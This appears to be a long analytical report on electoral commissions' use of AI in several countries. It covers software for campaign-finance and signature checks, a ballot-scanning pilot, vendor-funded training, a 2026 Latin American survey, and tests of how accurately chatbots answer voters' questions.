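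In the United Kingdom, parties must provide an invoice or receipt for any campaign spending over £200. They do not have to file online, so staff sort much of the material by hand, and publishing the full returns can take a year. A team of four researchers, including one of the report's authors, spent two years classifying the invoices from the 2019 election. They used the results to train an AI tool, which analysed the 2024 returns in under a week.

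The time saved is impressive, but the two periods are not quite comparable, because the tool could not have existed without the two years of manual work. Power and Jeong, who have been developing such tools, do not give an error rate for this one. The UK commission itself was still at an early stage with AI.

Mexican parties must report campaign expenses every 72 hours, and the electoral commission's software matches transactions with those reports during the campaign. Another tool, Maria, checks suppliers' receipts against a national register. Lithuania uses simpler algorithms that fill in details a party has already supplied and detect duplicate membership fees.

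Financial checks are a sensible place to start because mistakes are easier to correct. If software wrongly flags an invoice, an official can ask the party for an explanation, and no voter loses a ballot. Power and Jeong recommend that such tools only raise red flags, leaving people to investigate. In the interviews, some officials said colleagues distrusted AI or feared for their jobs. Others said colleagues accepted its results without checking them, which removes the human oversight that the recommendation depends on.

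The report wrongly treats "supervised" machine learning as a form of human oversight. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples that people have labelled. Officials can check the trained model's results or leave them unchecked, and the same is true of an "unsupervised" model, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. A commission that wants human oversight has to ask who reviews the output, whichever kind of model it buys.

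### The Skills Hub

In April 2026 the AI + Elections Clinic at Arizona State University, working with Microsoft, International IDEA and others, launched the *AI + Elections Clinic Skills Hub*, a website of practical material for election officials. It offers tools and a library of ready-made prompts for AI models. International IDEA wrote the site's studies of Albania, Australia, Estonia, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom, based on interviews with those countries' electoral commissions.

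During partial mayoral elections in 2025, Albania's election commission tested software that read ballots as polling staff held them up to be scanned. The commission used the software at only three per cent of polling locations and continued the manual count alongside it, much as Juneja's guide had suggested. The software was accurate at first. As the night went on, tired staff held the ballots up too briefly, and the software tended to count votes twice. Handling also made the marks on the paper fainter, so the software often failed to count valid ballots.

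A laboratory test with fresh ballots and rested staff would probably have missed both faults. International IDEA's *From pilot to policy* concludes that commissions need to test systems in real conditions. The article does not give the number of errors, so other commissions cannot tell how bad the problem was.

Australia takes a more conservative approach and keeps voting and other core tasks free of digital technology. Its commission has appointed one official to lead AI development and another to be accountable for its responsible use, and any employee can join its working group on AI. The government also runs a test environment where agencies can try out tools without depending on a vendor. Few small commissions could copy all this, but many could publish a statement, as Australian agencies do, listing the AI tools they use and what they use them for.

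### Who paid for the training

Microsoft and OpenAI had a commercial interest in the officials whose training they funded. Microsoft's experts also taught alongside International IDEA's in Kuala Lumpur, according to *Executive Workshop by International IDEA*, by the Indian Association for Democratic Reforms (ADR), which attended. Vendors most often offered participants privately hosted language models for analysing documents and informing voters. Both funders sell language models, although International IDEA does not say which companies made the offers.

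The funders also gained goodwill. The Central Election Commission of Albania's *Microsoft and OpenAI, Training in Tirana on Artificial Intelligence application in elections* (2024) names the companies in its headline and International IDEA only in the text. According to the notice, the election commissioner, Ilirjan Celibashi, considered the event all the more special because of the companies' support. He also predicted that chatbots would answer voters' questions "correctly and quickly", a more hopeful view than that of the programme's own articles.

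In those articles, staff warn that vendors may put commercial interests and speed ahead of the needs of elections, and that outsourcing can hand control to companies that voters cannot hold to account. The Johannesburg article objects to "one-size-fits-all" products, and Fernández Gibaja writes that AI may never be completely accurate. Outside experts also taught in the programme, including Alia Yofira, whom International IDEA describes as a Jakarta-based researcher specialising in human rights and technology.

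But the warnings are about vendors in general. The Tirana article says that the world's largest chatbots gave voters wrong information before the 2024 European elections, but does not name them. International IDEA discloses who funded the programme on its project page and in its articles, but does not discuss the conflict of interest there. The funding does not seem to have turned the programme into a sales pitch, but it may have made staff less willing to criticise particular products. A commission needs that kind of advice most when it is considering a vendor's offer.

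Power and Jeong defend cooperation with such companies as an "uncomfortable necessity", because public bodies cannot match the salaries that technology firms pay. They want every partnership to be fully transparent and to protect the commission's independence. Their argument is reasonable for letting companies share their expertise, but less convincing for letting them fund training in how to judge their own products, which a government or foundation could pay for instead. Microsoft has remained involved since the workshops. It is a partner in the Skills Hub, and Arizona State University lists it as a sponsor of the clinic that runs the site.

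### Has the training changed anything?

Nobody appears to have measured whether commissions act differently after the training. International IDEA's account of 2025 covers events, partnerships and the people the organization reached. Albania hosted a workshop in December 2024 and tested its ballot software the following year. However, its commission has its own testing rules, the law required the pilot, and International IDEA does not claim credit for it.

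International IDEA could follow up without much difficulty by asking the 65 commissions whether they now have an ethics review for new technology, how many vendors' offers they have turned down, and whether they have tested a system before using it. The workshop survey provides a baseline for the first question if staff kept the original answers and can separate the commissions' answers from those of the civil society groups.

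## The Latin American survey and Casas-Zamora's public case, 2026

In July 2026 International IDEA published *Inteligencia artificial y gestión electoral* (Gómez and Martínez Elebi 2026), a survey of how Latin American electoral commissions use AI in their own work. It draws on questionnaires from 13 commissions in ten countries and seven interviews with officials in six of them. Gustavo Gómez directs OBSERVACOM, a Latin American observatory of media and internet regulation. Carolina Martínez Elebi is a university lecturer and consultant on the social effects of technology. The study carries the usual disclaimer.

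The ten countries are Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay. Brazil, which has the region's largest electorate, appears only in a box about its campaign rules.

### Thirteen commissions describe themselves

The questionnaire took its list of possible uses from Juneja's guide. Commissions reported whether they were actively using AI, piloting it, exploring it or doing none of these in each of six areas of work. They also answered questions about risk assessment, redress and what they tell the public. The questionnaire did not cover how often their systems make mistakes or what they cost, and the study did not test the systems, so it can show what commissions say they do but not whether any of it works.

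The number of respondents is also unclear. The methods chapter gives 13, the concluding chapter refers to ten, and the annex names 11. The annex leaves out Colombia's National Electoral Council and the Dominican Republic's Central Electoral Board, probably by mistake, since the country chapters describe both bodies' answers. For each commission it lists, the annex names one official, and their jobs range from head of communications in Chile to director of technology in Bolivia. Officials in such different jobs may know about different systems.

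Commissions also disagreed about what counts as AI. Colombia's civil registry, which runs the country's elections, reported facial recognition as an active use of AI. Costa Rica's electoral tribunal also has biometric identification tools, but it regards many of its systems as automation. The blank space for Costa Rica on the study's map of AI use may reflect a narrower definition of AI.

### Mostly chatbots and monitoring

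Going by the country chapters, five of the 13 commissions had clearly used AI: those of Chile, Mexico and Costa Rica, Colombia's civil registry and Argentina's National Electoral Directorate. Four others were running pilots or exploring its use, though Panama's already monitored campaigns online. Bolivia, Uruguay and the Dominican electoral court were not using AI, and Ecuador had only tested it for network security.

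Most of the tools support staff or inform the public. Chile, Costa Rica and Argentina have chatbots, and Costa Rica's tribunal worked with the country's main public university to build one about candidates. Commissions in seven countries were using or exploring software to follow political conversation on social media. Gómez and Martínez Elebi found that worry about deepfakes and disinformation was one of the main reasons for adopting AI.

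Uses closer to the vote were rarer and narrower. In 2025 Argentina's directorate used AI to rotate upside-down scans of results sheets, make the scans easier for software to read, and flag possible inconsistencies. Mexico's commission was exploring software that reads results sheets for its preliminary count. AI did not replace a central electoral decision in any country.

Almost every commission raised concerns about security, privacy, bias or transparency, but few described audits, outside control or a remedy for people harmed by errors. Costa Rican staff were already using AI tools on their own initiative to plan logistics, without settled internal rules. Mexico was further ahead, with a specialist group that reviews proposed tools before anyone uses them.

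Digital experience didn't predict which commissions would adopt AI. Ecuador's elections are highly digitised, yet its commission was waiting for specific rules and was concerned about voters' personal data. Colombia's registry, which had gone furthest in some respects, said its main difficulty was its own staff's distrust of the technology.

### Colombia's signatures and Chile's results

Independent candidates in Colombia need signatures from citizens to get on the ballot. For the latest elections, they submitted more than 26 million. The registry built its own software to check them, using optical character recognition and machine learning. The software reads the forms, compares the entries with official databases, looks for duplicates and suspicious patterns, and then alerts specialists. According to the registry, this greatly reduced processing time, and people still validated the results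 at key stages.

This is a sensible use of AI, because checking 26 million entries by hand would be slow and tired clerks make mistakes too. But at this scale, even small error rates matter. If the software wrongly flagged one per cent of the signatures, specialists would have to identify and restore about 260,000 valid ones, and a candidate close to the threshold could lose a place on the ballot if they missed some. The study doesn't report the error rate, the time saved, how many alerts people reviewed, or whether anyone checked a sample of the signatures that the software accepted.

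The registry runs its systems on its own servers and avoids processing sensitive data elsewhere. It has a permanent unit for data analysis and AI, with formal procedures for assessing risk. This arrangement gives the registry more control than a commission that sends voter data to a vendor, but it requires staff and equipment that many commissions do not have.

Chile's electoral service uses AI after people have voted and the ballots have been counted, largely by hand. The software compares figures from parallel counting systems and looks for anomalies as results come in. It also checks the numbers staff have typed against scanned results sheets to catch typing errors.

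The Chilean design is safer than Indonesia's, where an app misread results sheets and sent the numbers to a public website. A false alarm means only that an official has to look at a sheet again. If the software misses a discrepancy, the commission is no worse off than it was without the software, unless staff have stopped making their own checks because they trust it. The Chilean service trains employees about automated errors and hallucinations, and forbids them to put sensitive information into unauthorised outside tools.

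### Panama and Uruguay hold back

Panama's electoral tribunal does not use AI to maintain the voter list or count votes. It updates the list through the civil registry, and citizens at the polling stations count the votes by hand. When it considers a new tool, it asks whether the benefit justifies the money and staff time, given an election's other needs. Uruguay's electoral court uses no AI and had no plans to introduce any soon, mainly because of concerns about legal risks, information security and transparency. It still saw possible uses in maintaining the voter list, responding to cyberattacks and examining parties' accounts.

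Gómez and Martínez Elebi treat both cases as deliberate restraint and argue that the region's caution can be an appropriate response to risks that few commissions know how to control. Panama's restraint was only partly deliberate, since its tribunal wanted a chatbot for the last election but lacked the time and money to finish it.

A commission that holds back from adopting AI still needs rules, because a clerk could paste voters' details into a public chatbot. Panama's tribunal was worried that employees were using public AI tools without supervision, but it had no AI guidelines and no regular training.

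### Ten recommendations

The study ends with ten recommendations, which update the eight in Juneja's guide:

1. Build internal capacity before expanding the use of AI.
2. Adopt rules covering necessity, proportionality, human oversight, redress and transparency.
3. Make monitoring of the information environment a permanent function.
4. Require human oversight wherever AI directly affects people's rights.
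5. Press for national laws and regional standards written for elections.
6. Assess the risks before every deployment, with attention to vulnerable groups.
7. Avoid depending on private vendors for sensitive functions.
8. Share experience and technical help across the region.
9. Include AI in plans for election cybersecurity.
10. Tell the public which systems the commission uses, for what purpose, and with what safeguards and supervision.

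Much of this repeats the earlier advice, but in a more useful order. Building expertise, which came last in 2024, now comes first. Commissions must also now assess risks before each deployment, while they can still reject the system. Juneja had recommended continuous audits, which mostly find problems in systems already running.

Redress is the most important addition for an individual voter. Human oversight won't prevent every wrong decision, so voters need a quick way to have errors corrected. The new study also gives firmer advice on vendors. Juneja wanted commissions to hold them to high standards, while the study recommends that commissions keep control of sensitive functions, for example by developing their own tools. Publishing a list of systems, as the study recommends, would let journalists and parties ask about each one before a dispute arises.

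The third recommendation has less support. The survey shows that many commissions monitor social media, but it contains no evidence that monitoring helped them correct falsehoods sooner or kept any voter from being misled. Gómez and Martínez Elebi still want commissions that do not yet monitor social media to consider it a priority, which is a stronger recommendation than their defence of caution would suggest. The study also contains little about how to stop a partisan commission from abusing such monitoring.

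### The essay for Santo Domingo

On 29 and 30 July 2026, International IDEA and the Dominican electoral board, the Junta Central Electoral (JCE), held a regional seminar on AI in Santo Domingo to promote safe, ethical and transparent use of technology in elections. Electoral authorities from 21 countries attended, according to the JCE's *JCE e IDEA Internacional culminan II Seminario Regional* (2026). The JCE was piloting a social media monitoring tool, with less structured risk assessment than the Dominican electoral court was calling for.

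El Día's *IDEA Internacional destaca avances democráticos de RD* (2026) reported that, on the eve of the seminar, Casas-Zamora praised the Dominican Republic's democratic progress and warned that electoral institutions had to prepare for AI. He made the case at greater length in an essay, *El desafío de la inteligencia artificial para la democracia* (2026), which Panama's La Prensa published on 1 August. Latinoamérica 21 published an English version, *The challenge of artificial intelligence for democracy*.

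Casas-Zamora begins by claiming that AI is already part of democracy and is changing how people get information, how campaigns persuade them and who holds power. He considers it an open question whether democracies can bring AI under their own rules before undemocratic powers impose theirs.

He then discusses elections, where democracy becomes practical tasks such as counting votes and handing over power. These tasks depend on clear law, impartial officials and competent administration, but above all on public trust. AI threatens that trust by making disinformation cheaper, faster and more convincing, and it could overwhelm commissions. It could also help them analyse information, detect interference and publish voting information in several languages.

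Casas-Zamora writes that stopping technological change is "neither possible nor desirable", so the task is to govern it democratically. He thinks this raises political as well as technical questions. He asks about the design of the systems that carry online public debate, the data used to train AI for elections, and how officials can keep meaningful oversight of automated tools. He also asks how small states and poorly funded commissions can avoid falling behind, and how to ensure that AI systems give voters reasonably accurate and balanced information.

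Casas-Zamora advises electoral commissions to prepare before a crisis. He says they should urgently look for their weak points, write procedures, train staff, build relations with the media and platforms, and explain their work to the public. He also sees a role for governments, researchers, civil society and international organisations. He warns against a purely defensive approach and wants everyone involved to look for uses of AI that widen participation or make institutions more accountable.

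The essay is much more specific than his recorded remarks of eight months earlier. According to International IDEA's one-sentence summary, when he opened the online exchange for member states in December 2025, he stressed the need to handle new technologies safely and responsibly to protect elections. Responsible use is a theme of both, but the political questions and the search for good uses appear only in the essay. The summary is too short to show that he had changed his mind.

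### How urgent is it?

The survey supports part of his case. Several commissions already use AI without clear internal rules, and Costa Rica's experience shows that staff won't wait for a policy before using it. Commissions urgently need those rules, whether or not deepfakes ever decide an election.

The survey offers less support for Casas-Zamora's warning that AI could irreversibly contaminate the information environment. It recorded how worried commissions were, which is a reason to take the subject seriously, but it did not measure the damage. Participants in the earlier workshops had said that AI changed the problem of distorted information only marginally.

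Marcela Ríos Tobar (2026), whom International IDEA thanks in the study for her review, argues in *De Colombia a Brasil* that the elections since 2024 call for a less alarmist but much more proactive approach. She cites a German Marshall Fund report that found significant deepfake campaigns in 39 per cent of the elections it monitored in 30 countries from late 2023. She adds that AI-assisted disinformation fed claims of fraud in Latin America's 2026 elections.

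Ríos Tobar also reads the survey as confirming that the region's commissions are moving from exploring AI to adopting it. That claim is stronger than the study's own description of adoption as limited, uneven and at an early stage. One survey also cannot establish a trend, so International IDEA would have to repeat it, as the study recommends.

No commission can halt the development of AI or keep campaigns from using it, but any commission can keep counting votes by hand, so Casas-Zamora's point about stopping technology does not determine what a commission should buy. He never says that every commission must adopt AI, and he insists on safeguards for those that do. Still, his call to promote every use that widens participation could encourage officials to see a decision not to adopt AI as a failure. Fernández Gibaja's rule, "If it works, don't break it", is better guidance for a commission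 whose current methods are reliable and trusted.

Every commission has a duty to prepare, whether or not it uses AI itself. Some of this preparation requires few resources. A commission can decide in advance who will respond to a false report about voting hours, keep a list of contacts at broadcasters and platforms, and give staff a page of instructions on what they must never put into a chatbot.

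Other parts are too expensive for a poor commission, including secure servers and a team that can examine a vendor's model. Casas-Zamora raises this problem but does not say who should pay. He says international organisations should bring people together, give support and raise the alarm. Gómez and Martínez Elebi propose regional cooperation but do not estimate its cost. If several small commissions shared a technical team, they could at least get independent advice before signing a contract. Someone would still have to fund the team between elections, when interest and donations tend to fall.

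### What chatbots tell voters

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a test of seven AI products partly answered Casas-Zamora's question about accurate information. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that by late October the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers to common voter questions across 63 closely fought races.

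About 14 per cent of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Nearly 6 per cent contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report on the test.

Error rates varied widely between products. One in three of Claude's answers on voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, an error that could prevent someone from voting.

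OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed parts of the findings, and Microsoft gave a general statement, according to Bot Mutiny.

Other evidence from 2026 is more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that the fair comparison is with existing search tools, which were never neutral either. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have sent voters to an ordinary internet search, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate and few people would spend hours researching in a county office.

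Those are good reasons not to tell voters to avoid chatbots altogether. But recognising Russian propaganda is a different task from giving the right deadline for one district, which may have changed last month. For dates and documents, voters can also use the commission's own website, which is better than a search engine. Velez would like election tools to draw on a checked database, much as Juneja had recommended for commissions' chatbots.

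Gardner also reports significant gaps in the test between the answers to English and Spanish questions. These gaps complicate one of the benefits Casas-Zamora lists for AI, which is publishing election information in several languages. A commission that translates its guidance with AI would need a fluent speaker to check each version.

The American results don't show how well the chatbots run by commissions in Chile, Costa Rica or Argentina perform, since a chatbot limited to approved documents should make fewer mistakes. The survey doesn't include error rates for these chatbots either. A commission could fairly cheaply test its chatbot on a few hundred questions from real voters, have an official mark the answers, and publish the score before the election.
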